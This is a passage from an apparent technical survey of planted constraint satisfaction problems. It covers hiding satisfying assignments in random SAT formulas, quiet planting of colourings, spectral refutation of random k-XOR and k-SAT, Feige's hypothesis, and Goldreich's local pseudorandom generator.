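The quartic speed-up is relative to the classical Kikuchi method at the same level, and Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that this method is the fastest possible. In one of their examples, a 4-XOR problem with a noise rate of 37.5 percent, the classical method takes about n^32 steps and the quantum algorithm about n^10. They estimate that instances beyond the reach of classical computers would need 10^15 to 10^16 Toffoli gates, a basic but resource-intensive quantum operation. The method does not apply to planted clique, whose data already form a matrix.

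Kothari and Xu's result matters for these claims. If higher levels did not lower the required signal, unfolding would do the same job in nearly linear time, and there would be no need to speed up the slower method.

*A Classical Quadratic Speedup for Planted kXOR* (2025) presents a faster classical algorithm that looks for short cycles in the graph behind the Kikuchi matrix instead of computing eigenvalues. For large enough constant k, it reduces the quantum advantage from quartic to quadratic, although it needs as much memory as time. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues still list tensor PCA and noisy k-XOR among the problems with good evidence for a more than quadratic quantum speed-up in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026). They caution that classical algorithms keep improving, and that better scaling does not guarantee a faster computation at any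 practical size.

According to *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR*, the quantum speed-up for k-XOR is nearly quartic when ℓ grows more slowly than any power of n, but for larger ℓ an additional factor of ℓ^O(ℓ) may cancel much of the gain. The paper claims no quantum speed-up for refutation, because the quantum eigenvalue measurement can err and so does not certify that an instance has no solution.

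## Hiding a satisfying assignment in a random formula

In tensor PCA, the generator adds the signal to independent noise. A generator for satisfiability problems must instead choose constraints that the planted solution satisfies, and this choice can reveal the solution.

People who test SAT solvers need random formulas that are known to be satisfiable. Otherwise, when a local search finds no satisfying assignment, the tester can't tell whether the search missed one or none exists. Random 3-SAT formulas seem hardest near 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none are satisfiable above that density. Filtering out the unsatisfiable ones requires a complete solver, which is feasible only for small formulas.

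### The leak in naive planting

A 3-SAT clause contains three literals, each a variable or its negation, and at least one must be true. The obvious way to generate a formula with a hidden satisfying assignment is to draw a random assignment A, then draw random clauses and discard those that A violates.

Under A, the three literals of a clause have eight possible patterns of true and false, and the generator discards only the all-false pattern. The remaining seven patterns contain 12 true literals out of 21, so each literal is true under A with probability 4/7. A variable that A makes true therefore appears without negation in about 57 percent of its clauses.

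A solver can therefore take a majority vote, giving each variable the value that makes most of its literals true. With ten clauses per variable, each variable appears about 30 times, and the vote is right for about 78 percent of the variables. With 100 clauses per variable, it is right for more than 99 percent. Getting every variable right requires on the order of n log n clauses in total.

Other methods exploit the same bias. *Can rare SAT formulas be easily recognized?* cites a proof by Feige, Mossel and Vilenchik that a simple message-passing algorithm solves naively planted formulas in polynomial time, with a success probability that approaches 1 as the number of clauses per variable grows.

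### Removing the bias

In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed planting A together with its complement, the assignment that flips every variable. The generator now also discards clauses whose literals are all true under A. Together, the six remaining patterns contain equally many true and false literals, so the majority vote gives no information about A.

They tested zChaff, a complete solver, on formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and 20 to 60 clauses per variable. The complement-pair formulas were almost as hard for it as unsatisfiable random ones, while naively planted formulas took between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branching steps. They also tested WalkSAT, a local search that flips one variable at a time. With 10,000 variables and a density below the satisfiability threshold, it needed about as many flips for complement-pair formulas as for random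 ones. It solved them much faster when it started from an assignment that already agreed with A on 75 percent of the variables.

This planting still leaves the literals in a clause correlated. Any two of them have the same truth value in only two of the six patterns, a third of the time instead of half. Once WalkSAT happens to set a few variables to match A or its complement, neighbouring variables tend to match it too. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, report that WalkSAT's running time on these formulas grows only polynomially.

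Their alternative plants a single assignment but makes clauses with many true literals rarer. A clause with t true literals gets a weight of q^t for some q below 1, and clauses with t = 0 remain forbidden. To find the value of q that removes the bias, consider one literal of a clause. If it is true, the other two literals can have any values, and the weights of these patterns add up to q(1 + q)². If it is false, the other two cannot both be false, and the weights add up to (1 + q)² − 1. The literal is equally likely to be true or false when

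q(1 + q)² = (1 + q)² − 1.

Expanding both sides and dividing by q gives q² + q = 1, so q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. About 57 percent of the clauses then have one true literal, 35 percent have two and 7 percent have three.

In experiments, these balanced formulas were about as hard for zChaff as random ones. Survey propagation, a message-passing solver from statistical physics, failed on both kinds at about 4.25 clauses per variable. WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially. But the literals in a clause are still correlated, since two given literals have the same truth value only 38 percent of the time.

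The generator can remove this correlation as well by allowing only clauses with an odd number of true literals. There are four such patterns, three with a single true literal and one with all three true. Any two literals then take the four combinations of true and false equally often. But each clause now fixes the parity of three variables, so Gaussian elimination finds the solution.

### Distribution complexity

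*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) describes all these generators with one model. A probability distribution over the true/false patterns of a clause's literals under A determines how often each kind of clause appears. The variable y_i is +1 if the i-th literal of a clause is true under A and −1 if it is false. The distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest nonempty set of positions for which the product of the y_i has a nonzero mean. Any r − 1 literals in a clause therefore behave like independent fair coins, but some group of r literals does not.

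| Planting rule for 3-SAT | Chance that a literal is true | Chance that two literals have the same value | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |
| Assignment and complement | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Weights q^t with q = 0.618 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Odd number of true literals | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Known algorithms need about n^(r/2) clauses when r is at least 2, because the r correlated literals in each clause give a noisy r-XOR equation. In a complement-pair formula, for example, the first two literals of a clause have opposite truth values with probability 2/3, so each clause gives a parity equation on two variables that is correct with that probability. A solves the resulting noisy 2-XOR system up to a flip of all variables.

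For even r, the solver can arrange the equations in a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to groups of r/2 variables, much like unfolding a tensor. The matrix has about n^(r/2) rows. A spectral method works once a typical row contains about log n equations, or about n^(r/2) log n equations in total.

When r = 3, the variables of an equation can't be split into two equal groups, but adding two equations that share a variable cancels that variable and leaves an equation on the other four. With m equations, each variable appears in about m/n of them, so about m²/n pairs of equations share a variable. The four-variable matrix needs about n² equations, and setting m²/n equal to n² gives m = n^(3/2).

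*Subsampled Power Iteration* gives an algorithm that recovers A exactly from about n^(r/2) log n clauses for every r ≥ 2, in time of the same order.

Keeping the planting rule secret doesn't make a planted formula much harder to solve. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the $n^{k/2}$ Threshold* (Basu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to solve one without knowing the rule. The algorithm extracts an XOR system for each nonempty set of clause positions and each sign of the correlation, which gives only 14 systems for 3-SAT, and tries to solve each one.

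Feldman and colleagues prove a lower bound for a stronger version of the statistical query model, in which each query sorts a fresh random clause into one of L categories. Detecting the planted assignment in this model takes at least about n^r/L queries. When L = n^(r/2), the bound is n^(r/2) queries, which matches the number of clauses that power iteration needs, up to logarithmic factors.

For clauses with k literals, r is at most k, and only parity distributions reach this maximum. Adding noise to them stops Gaussian elimination but also produces some clauses that A violates. So if a generator must both guarantee satisfiability and resist elimination, r can be at most k − 1, which is 2 for 3-SAT.

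Feldman and colleagues give a 4-SAT example with r = 3. The number of true literals in a clause is 1 or 2 with probability 3/8 each, and 3 or 4 with probability 1/8 each. Any two literals in a clause behave like independent fair coin tosses, but any three are all true with probability 5/32 instead of 4/32. Known algorithms need about n^(3/2) clauses to exploit this excess.

Feldman and colleagues conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm needs about n^(r/2) clauses if random clauses replace a constant fraction of the planted ones. An earlier version excluded only distributions with a simple algebraic form, which was meant to rule out Gaussian elimination. Applebaum and Lovett refuted that version with an algorithm that combines elimination with fixing some variables.

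### Planting without changing the distribution

Researchers call a planting quiet when planted and random instances have nearly the same distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart. They also use the term when the distributions differ but nobody knows an efficient test.

Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions*, explain the statistical kind with a table. It has a row for every assignment, a column for every formula with m clauses, and a 1 wherever the assignment satisfies the formula. Planting chooses a random row and then a random 1 in that row. Drawing a random formula and then a random solution to it means choosing a random column and then a random 1 in that column. By symmetry, every row contains the same number of 1s. If every column did too, the two procedures would produce the same distribution.

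The number of 1s in a column is the formula's number of solutions, Z. Planting therefore produces each formula with probability proportional to Z, as *On the number of solutions in random hypergraph 2-colouring* (2016) notes for a colouring problem. The likelihood ratio from the low-degree method is

L = Z / E_Q[Z],

so planting is quiet if most random formulas have roughly the average number of solutions.

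The second-moment method checks this by computing E_Q[L²], which equals E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]². Suppose this ratio stays below a constant C as n grows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every event E satisfies

P(E) ≤ √(C · Q(E)).

An event that almost never happens for random formulas therefore almost never happens for planted ones. A reliable detector would contradict this, because it would output "planted" on nearly all planted formulas and almost no random ones. So reliable detection is impossible even with unlimited computation.

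E_Q[Z²] is the sum, over all pairs of assignments, of the probability that both satisfy the formula. Most pairs agree on about half of the variables, and together they contribute about E_Q[Z]². The ratio E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² stays bounded if the more similar pairs do not dominate the sum, but in ordinary k-SAT they do. Two assignments that agree on slightly more than half of the variables are more likely to both satisfy a given clause, and this small effect adds up over many clauses. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan note that the ratio is exponentially large at every constant clause density.

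Requiring each clause to have at least one true and one false literal removes this effect, just as it removed the bias of single literals. If we count only assignments that meet this requirement, the second-moment method works up to 2^(k−1) ln 2 − 3/2 clauses per variable. In this range, complement-pair formulas are nearly indistinguishable from random ones. For clauses of five literals, the range ends at about 9.6 clauses per variable, compared with a satisfiability threshold of about 21.

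### Planted colourings

Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, coined the term "quiet planting" for a problem where planting needs no special weights. The generator gives each vertex one of K colours at random, then adds random edges between vertices of different colours until the average degree is c.

In a random graph of moderate degree, the proper colourings form exponentially many clusters, and no series of small changes leads from one cluster to another. Planting a colouring adds one more cluster, which makes no noticeable difference among so many. At a higher degree, called the condensation threshold, a few large clusters begin to contain most of a random graph's colourings. Above this threshold, the planted cluster contains more colourings than all the others together. Krzakala and Zdeborová argue that planted and random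 graphs are asymptotically equivalent at every degree below this threshold.

*Optimization of the dynamic transition in the continuous coloring problem* (2021) adds the condition that the planted cluster resemble the typical clusters of the random graph. The argument also requires that belief propagation on a random graph have a solution in which every colour is equally likely at every vertex. Ordinary k-SAT fails the corresponding condition, because a variable that appears mostly without negation is more likely to be true.

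Krzakala and Zdeborová's derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved an equivalence between planted and random graphs up to average degree 3.83 for three colours and 7.81 for four. Their proof allows Z to differ from its mean by a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential, so a property of planted graphs carries over to random graphs only if the probability that it fails in planted graphs is extremely small.

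*Planting colourings silently* (2014) removed this restriction under certain conditions, so the probability of failure only has to tend to zero. *Rigid colourings of hypergraphs and contiguity* (2018) did the same for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. These results help in studying a typical colouring of a random graph, which is otherwise difficult to sample. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan used planting to show that, for large K, the colourings split into isolated clusters near average degree K ln K, about where known algorithms stop working.

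Quiet planting can still leave a slight trace. *Planting colourings silently* attributes the remaining variation in Z to the number of short cycles in the graph. With four colours and average degree 6, for example, a large random graph contains 36 triangles on average, and a planted graph contains 32. The standard deviation is about 6, so counting triangles distinguishes the two better than guessing but is often wrong.

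Longer cycles explain when detection becomes easy. Measure the difference in the average number of cycles of length ℓ in standard deviations. Its square is about

((K − 1)²/(2ℓ)) · (c/(K − 1)²)^ℓ.

As the cycles get longer, the difference shrinks if c is below (K − 1)² and grows if c is above it, in which case long enough cycles reveal the planting.

Krzakala and Zdeborová find the same threshold in a different way. When belief propagation starts without information about the planted colouring, it stays at the answer in which all colours are equally likely until the average degree exceeds (K − 1)², and then it moves to the planted colouring. With K = 5 colours, the threshold is an average degree of 16, which they confirmed on a graph of 100,000 vertices.

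Random graphs stop being 5-colourable at a lower degree than this. Between the two degrees, an exhaustive search detects the planting by checking whether a colouring exists. But belief propagation, simulated annealing and the other solvers that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried did not find a colouring in polynomial time. In this range, the planting is quiet only in the computational sense. The same is true of planted formulas with r ≥ 3 that have many more than n clauses but far fewer than n^(r/2), provided Gaussian elimination does not apply.

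### Quiet but easy, leaky but hard

A quietly planted instance can be easy because the solver doesn't need to find the planted solution. A simple greedy algorithm colours random graphs with K colours up to average degree K ln K, about half the largest degree at which such colourings exist. The inequality for P(E) implies that an algorithm that succeeds on almost all random graphs also succeeds on almost all quietly planted ones. The greedy algorithm therefore works on planted graphs too, though it usually returns a different colouring from the planted one.

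Krzakala and Zdeborová conclude that planted 3-colouring is easy at every average degree. The planted cluster becomes separate at average degree 4, which is also (K − 1)² for K = 3 colours, the threshold above which belief propagation can find the cluster.

A leak helps a solver only if the solver uses it and the formula has enough clauses. Feldman and colleagues note that about √n log n naively planted clauses are enough to find an assignment that agrees with A on slightly more than half of the variables. With so few clauses, most variables do not appear in the formula, so no algorithm could recover A completely.

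Some solvers fail to exploit the bias even when the formula has many more clauses. Achlioptas and colleagues tested Satz, a complete solver that always tries false before true for each variable. Since A is random, this order is as likely to be wrong as right, and naively planted formulas were about as hard for Satz as unsatisfiable ones. Survey propagation solved naively planted formulas only up to about 5.6 clauses per variable, which surprised the researchers because the bias becomes clearer as clauses are added.

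Jia and colleagues went further by setting q below 0.618, which makes literals more often false than true under A. With q = 0.4, a literal is true only about 45 percent of the time. This bias leads local search away from A. At low densities the search finds other solutions far from A, but at higher densities these disappear and it keeps searching in the wrong region. WalkSAT could not solve typical formulas with 200 variables and more than about five clauses per variable, even with 100 million flips.

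These formulas defeat standard solvers, but the planting is not quiet. Someone who knows the generator can reverse the majority vote by giving each variable the value that makes most of its literals false. At five clauses per variable and q = 0.4, this matches A on about 65 percent of the variables, and the proportion rises towards 100 percent as the number of clauses grows. Basu and colleagues' method tries both signs of the bias, so its direction need not be known in advance, and recovers A from about n log n clauses.

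## Refuting random formulas and finding planted solutions

Refuting a random formula is the reverse of solving a planted one, because the task is to prove that no solution exists.

A fixed assignment satisfies a random 3-SAT clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n · (7/8)^m satisfying assignments in expectation. This number tends to zero once there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable. More careful counting lowers this figure to 4.49 (Kothari, Mori et al., 2017, *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*), and the true threshold seems to be near 4.27. For 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, the expected number is about 2^(−9,265), so such a formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. But this calculation is about random formulas in general, and a refutation algorithm must prove that the particular formula it receives is unsatisfiable.

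Case analysis provides such a proof if there are enough clauses. Setting a variable to true shortens every clause that contains its negation to two literals, which affects about 3m/(2n) clauses. A random 2-SAT formula with more than n clauses is usually unsatisfiable, and a fast algorithm can confirm this. If setting the variable to false also leads to a contradiction, the whole formula has no solution. The method needs about 2n²/3 clauses, or 67 million for 10,000 variables.

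The best polynomial-time refuters use eigenvalues instead of case analysis and need about n^(3/2) clauses, or one million when n is 10,000. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, trace this approach to work by Goerdt and Krivelevich in 2001. Most SAT solvers produce proofs in resolution, a system that derives new clauses from pairs of old ones. When the number of clauses is smaller than n^(3/2) by a factor of a power of n, the length of resolution proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n.

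### Refuting 4-XOR with eigenvalues

The spectral method is simplest for 4-XOR. If the variables take the values +1 and −1, each equation has the form x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l = b. In a null instance, every b is a fair coin toss. Gaussian elimination can usually prove that no assignment satisfies all the equations, but strong refutation requires a proof that no assignment satisfies much more than half of them.

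For an assignment x, let S(x) be the sum of b·x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l over all m equations. This is the number of satisfied equations minus the number of violated ones, so x satisfies a fraction 1/2 + S(x)/(2m). The refuter bounds S(x) for all 2^n assignments at once:

1. Build a matrix A with a row and a column for each of the n² ordered pairs of variables. For each equation, write b in row (i, j) and column (k, l), and again in the mirror position. All other entries are 0.
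2. For any assignment x, let y be the vector whose n² entries are the products x_i·x_j. Then yᵀAy = 2S(x).
3. Let ‖A‖ be the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of A. Since every entry of y is +1 or −1, the squared length of y is n², and so S(x) ≤ ‖A‖·n²/2.
4. An average row has d = 2m/n² nonzero entries with random signs. When d is well above log n, ‖A‖ is about 2√d, which gives S(x) ≤ n√(2m).

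Therefore, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1/2 + n/√(2m) of the equations. The refuter needs about n²/(2ε²) equations to certify a bound of 1/2 + ε. The bound is valid for every instance because the refuter computes ‖A‖ for the matrix it receives.

With 100 variables and 500,000 equations, each row of A has about 100 nonzero entries and ‖A‖ is about 20, so the refuter certifies that no assignment satisfies more than 60 percent of the equations. The true maximum is at most about 51 percent. The bound is loose because it covers every vector with n² entries, and the vector that attains ‖A‖ is usually not a list of products x_i·x_j.

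With fewer than n²/2 equations, the method proves nothing. A single nonzero entry in A makes ‖A‖ at least 1, so the method's bound on S(x) is at least n²/2, which is weaker than the trivial bound S(x) ≤ m.

For any even k, the matrix has n^(k/2) rows, and strong refutation takes about n^(k/2) equations, up to logarithmic factors. For 3-XOR, the refuter groups the equations by their first variable and writes S(x) as a sum of terms x_i·T_i(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S(x)² is at most n times the sum of the T_i(x)². Expanding each square multiplies pairs of equations that share x_i, and x_i cancels. The resulting equations have four variables, and as with planted formulas, there are enough of them once m is about n^(3/2). They are not independent, which makes the eigenvalue bound harder to prove.

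### From XOR to other constraints

Allen and colleagues extend this to every kind of constraint by writing the constraint as a polynomial. For a 3-SAT clause, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be +1 for true literals and −1 for false ones. The expression

7/8 + (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/8 − (y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃)/8 + y₁y₂y₃/8

equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. Averaged over all clauses, each product of literals is the score of a random XOR instance on one, two or three variables. If the refuter certifies that all seven averages are close to zero for every assignment, then no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. The products of three literals need the most clauses, about n^(3/2). In general, about n^(k/2) constraints are enough for strong refutation of any constraint on k variables.

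Some constraints can be refuted with far fewer clauses. Suppose each clause has three literals, with values y₁, y₂, y₃ = ±1, and requires at least one to be true and at least one to be false. In a satisfied clause, exactly one of the three pairs of literals agrees, so y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃ = −1. But with slightly more than n clauses, the refuter can certify that this sum averages close to 0 for every assignment, so no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

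In a t-wise uniform distribution, any t of a constraint's k literals behave like independent fair coins. In general, if no such distribution produces only satisfying patterns, about n^(t/2) constraints are enough to refute. Ordinary 3-SAT has a 2-wise uniform distribution on satisfying patterns, which uses only patterns with an odd number of true literals, but no 3-wise uniform one, so its t is 3. The same 2-wise uniform distribution also hides a planted solution best. A refutation algorithm has to rule out every solution, however well hidden, so its threshold matches the one for finding a solution planted with the largest possible distribution complexity r.

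The refuter's guarantee can also improve in steps as the number of constraints grows. Suppose each constraint requires a majority of its 25 literals to be true. With slightly more than n constraints, the refuter can certify that no assignment satisfies more than about 96 percent of them. With about n² constraints, Allen and colleagues' method lowers this bound to 90 percent. The true maximum is close to 50 percent, but certifying that with the general n^(k/2) rule would take about n^12.5 constraints.

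These results all rely on random negations. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (Chan, d'Orsi and Xu, 2026) removed this requirement, solving a problem that had been open since 2015. Without negations, variables can be true more often than false, so the right condition is that any t of the variables in a constraint are independent and share the same distribution, which need not be uniform. For example, suppose each constraint requires exactly one of three variables to be true. If the variables share the same distribution, each is true with probability 1/3, and independence would make any two of them both true with probability 1/9. The constraint forbids this, so refutation needs only a number of constraints proportional to n.

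### Trading clauses for time

A slower refuter can work with fewer clauses. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, give algorithms that strongly refute k-XOR with about

n^(1 + (k/2 − 1)(1 − δ))

equations in time exp(n^δ), up to logarithmic factors, for any δ from 0 up to (but not including) 1. At δ = 0 this is the polynomial-time method, and as δ approaches 1 it approaches exhaustive search. For 3-XOR with δ = 1/2, about n^1.25 equations are enough in time exp(√n). With 10,000 variables, this means 100,000 equations and about 10^43 steps if we ignore the logarithms, compared with 2^10,000 assignments for exhaustive search. The same trade-off holds for 3-SAT.

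The improvement comes from larger matrices whose rows stand for larger groups of variables. Because a product of variables does not depend on their order, such a matrix can exclude many of the vectors that made the simple bound loose. Kikuchi matrices, introduced above for tensor PCA, give the same trade-off with a simpler proof.

Kothari and colleagues prove that sum-of-squares (SoS) algorithms cannot do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Refuting 3-SAT with Δ clauses per variable requires SoS degree at least of order n/(Δ² log Δ). At Δ = n^(1/4) this is about √n, which matches the running time of exp(√n). Their theorem covers every kind of constraint and also limits how strong a bound SoS can certify. In the majority example, constant-degree SoS cannot certify a bound noticeably below 96 percent until there are about n^(3/2) constraints.

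### Feige's hypothesis

In 2002, Uriel Feige hypothesized that for every small δ > 0 and every large enough constant Δ, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and Δn clauses, that every assignment violates at least a fraction δ of the clauses. Such a certificate would refute the formula and also rule out nearly satisfying assignments.

Feige used this to show that several worst-case optimization problems are hard to approximate, including finding the densest group of k vertices in a graph and splitting a graph into two equal halves with the fewest edges between them. The reductions turn a formula into an instance whose best value depends on whether the formula is nearly satisfiable. A good enough approximation algorithm would therefore refute random formulas, because its answer would prove that the instance's best value is one that no nearly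 satisfiable formula could produce.

The hypothesis concerns a constant number of clauses per variable, far below the roughly √n that known algorithms need. Later applications in cryptography and learning theory assume hardness with many more clauses, which is riskier. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived the hardness of three learning problems from the assumption that some constraints with pairwise uniform or nearly pairwise uniform distributions stay hard to refute with any polynomial number of clauses. Allen and colleagues disproved the assumption in all three cases. Majority constraints can be refuted once there are about n² of them, however many literals each one has. Later work recovered most of the learning results from assumptions about k-SAT and k-XOR.

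Accepting one of these assumptions also gives little reason to accept another. Buhai and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to reduce refuting random 4-SAT to refuting random 3-SAT, even when both have polynomially more than n clauses.

### Short refutations that nobody can find

In 2006, Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that random 3-SAT formulas with about n^1.4 clauses usually have refutations of polynomial size. For 10,000 variables, this is about 400,000 clauses instead of a million. But no one knows how to find these refutations in polynomial time.

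Their argument reads each clause as a parity equation requiring an odd number of true literals. A satisfying assignment must satisfy nearly all of these equations. It makes the clause polynomial average 1, and solving for the average of y₁y₂y₃ gives 1 plus terms that involve only single literals and pairs. Simple counts and eigenvalues certify that these terms are at most of order √(n/m), so the fraction of violated equations is too. With n^1.4 clauses, at most about n^1.2 equations are violated.

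The other half of the argument uses even covers, which are groups of equations in which every variable occurs an even number of times. Adding up the equations in a cover cancels all the variables. The right-hand sides are random, so about half of the covers give the contradiction 0 = 1, and any assignment violates at least one equation in each of those covers. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* by Bangachev (2026) gives a formula for the size of the shortest covers, which is about n^0.2 equations when there are n^1.4 equations in total. There is therefore room for about n^1.4/n^0.2 = n^1.2 separate covers. Slightly above n^1.4 clauses, the contradictory covers force more violations than a satisfying assignment allows.

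Anyone given the list of covers can check it quickly, but finding it by trying every group of n^0.2 clauses takes more than polynomial time. According to Bangachev, the question of when short covers can be found efficiently is wide open. Raghavendra and colleagues also leave open whether polynomial-size refutations exist for formulas with fewer than n^1.4 clauses.

### Finding a planted solution with the same number of clauses

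A solver can find the solution to a naively planted 3-SAT formula with only about n log n clauses, while a refuter needs n^(3/2). For noisy k-XOR at a constant noise rate, polynomial-time algorithms seem to need about n^(k/2) equations for both solving and refuting.

Songtao Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, gives a recovery algorithm with nearly the same trade-off as refutation. It runs in time n^(D+O(1)) and needs a constant multiple of

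n^(k/2) / (D^(k/2−1) · ρ²)

equations, where ρ = 1 − 2η is the planted advantage at noise rate η. The factor 1/ρ² is unavoidable, because a very noisy equation carries only about ρ² bits of information. In Basu and colleagues' earlier algorithm, the corresponding factor was 1/ρ^11. At a noise rate of 45 percent, ρ is 0.1, and the factor falls from a hundred billion to 100. The algorithm counts certain patterns of overlapping equations, using the same random colouring trick as Fu and Sohn's method for tensors.

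Mao also proves that polynomials of degree D fail below this number of equations, up to a constant factor that depends on k. The recovery theorem only covers D up to about 0.1·log n/log log n. This bound is less than 3 unless n exceeds 10^65, so the theorem describes how the problem scales and is not a practical guide to choosing D.

When the noise rate η falls with n, finding the solution becomes much easier than refutation. Bangachev studies detection methods based on even covers. If a planted system contains an even cover of L equations, their right-hand sides sum to 0 unless noise flips an odd number of them, which happens with probability at most Lη. In a null system, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A cover therefore helps detect the secret if L is well below 1/η.

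For 3-XOR at noise rate n^(−0.8), about 1 in 1,600 for 10,000 variables, the covers can contain up to about n^0.8 equations. Plain Gaussian elimination may return a cover of n + 1 equations, which is too long. A method based on earlier work by Alon and Feige finds shorter ones:

1. Choose a set of n^0.8 variables and keep the equations with exactly one variable in the set.
2. Treat the other two variables of each equation as an edge in a graph. If slightly more than n edges remain, by a small power of n, the graph has many short cycles, which are easy to find.
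3. Add up the equations along each cycle. The variables outside the set cancel, leaving an equation on the n^0.8 chosen variables.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to combine at most n^0.8 + 1 of these equations into an even cover.

About an n^(−0.2) fraction of the equations pass the first step, so the method needs slightly more than n^1.2 equations. For 10,000 variables, this is about 63,000 equations, compared with a million under the n^(3/2) rule. Short enough covers already exist with about n^1.1 equations, but nobody knows how to find them in polynomial time.

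Low-degree polynomials fail below n^(k/2) equations at every noise level, so the low-degree prediction is wrong here. This contradicts neither Hopkins's conjecture, which assumes a constant noise rate, nor the SoS lower bounds, which concern strong refutation, which takes far more than a single contradictory cover. However, SoS may not be the strongest method for refutation. Bangachev cites a 2026 algorithm by Kothari, Lin and Manohar that refutes noisy parity systems beyond the known SoS lower bounds.

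### When only the signs are random

In a semirandom instance, an adversary chooses which variables appear together, and only the signs or the noise are random. The simple matrix for 4-XOR can fail on such instances. If the adversary puts the same pair of variables in n² equations, one row of the matrix has n² nonzero entries and ‖A‖ is at least n. The bound on S(x) then grows to n³/2 and is useless unless the refuter first rescales the heavy rows.

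Guruswami, Hsieh, Kothari and Manohar (2023) showed in *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* that about n^(k/2) constraints are still enough to find an assignment that satisfies all but a vanishing fraction of them. Their algorithm cannot always recover the planted assignment, since the adversary may leave some variables out of the instance. The low-noise detection methods also carry over with small changes. Bangachev replaces the fixed set of variables with a random one and tries many such sets, because the adversary could avoid a fixed set.

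### Colouring separates recovery from refutation

Planted colouring shows that recovery can be easier than refutation even without a special noise level. Suppose every vertex in a random graph has exactly d neighbours, and let K be a large constant number of colours. Wein reports that detecting a planted colouring and recovering part of it become easy once d exceeds K², while refuting K-colourability becomes easy only once d exceeds 4K². For K = 20, these thresholds are 400 and 1,600, although random graphs stop being 20-colourable at a degree of about 120.

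The refutation threshold comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. Given a K-colouring, we can assign each colour a unit vector so that any two distinct colours' vectors have inner product −1/(K−1). Summing the inner products over all edges shows that the smallest eigenvalue is at most −d/(K−1). In a random graph, the smallest eigenvalue is about −2√(d−1). Once d exceeds about 4K², this is greater than −d/(K−1), so no K-colouring exists.

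When d is below 4K², a generator can plant a colouring that this test cannot detect. It gives every vertex the same number of neighbours in each of the other colours, so the planted eigenvalue is exactly −d/(K−1), which lies within the range of a random graph's eigenvalues. In an ordinary planted graph, these neighbour counts vary from vertex to vertex, and the variation pushes the planted eigenvalue outside that range once d exceeds about K². A recovery algorithm only has to handle ordinary planted graphs, but a refutation algorithm must also rule out balanced colourings, and no known polynomial-time algorithm does this when d is between K² and 4K².

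## Goldreich's local pseudorandom generator

Planted constraint satisfaction problems are also used in cryptography. Goldreich (2000) proposed one as a one-way function in *Candidate One-Way Functions Based on Expander Graphs*. The secret is a string of n random bits. A public list specifies m groups of d of these bits, and a fixed public predicate P maps each group to one output bit.

Goldreich took m = n and d between 7 and 16, and he preferred a predicate drawn at random and stored as a table. He thought inverting the function might take more than 2^100 steps with only a couple of hundred input bits. Later researchers mostly choose the groups at random, as the edges of a random hypergraph, and ask for more output. They write m = n^s and call s the stretch. If s is above 1, the output is longer than the random input, or seed. If, in addition, no efficient algorithm can tell the output from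 coin tosses, the function is a pseudorandom generator. It is local because each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

### An example with six secret bits

The most studied predicate has five inputs and adds a product to a parity:

P₅ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ (mod 2).

Let the secret be 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and apply P₅ to four groups:

- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ = 0
- y₂ = x₁ + x₄ + x₅ + x₂x₆ = 0
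- y₃ = x₂ + x₄ + x₆ + x₃x₅ = 0
- y₄ = x₃ + x₅ + x₆ + x₁x₄ = 1

An attacker knows the groups and the four output values. Each output is a constraint on five variables, and the secret satisfies all of them, so inverting the function means finding any solution to a planted CSP without noise. In this example, four other secrets give the same outputs, but when there are many more outputs than secret bits, the secret is usually the only solution.

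Under the null distribution, the groups stay the same but the outputs are independent fair coin tosses. An attacker with unlimited time can tell the two cases apart, because n secret bits produce at most 2^n of the 2^m possible output strings. Pseudorandomness therefore means that the planting is computationally quiet, so no efficient attacker can tell the cases apart.

The product x₄x₅ acts as noise. It is 0 three quarters of the time, so an output of P₅ agrees with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ three quarters of the time. A generator whose output length grows faster than linearly in n needs at least five inputs per output. Cryan and Miltersen ruled out three, and Mossel, Shpilka and Trevisan ruled out four, as Tan and Vasudevan (2025) recount in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*.

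### Correlation with a few inputs

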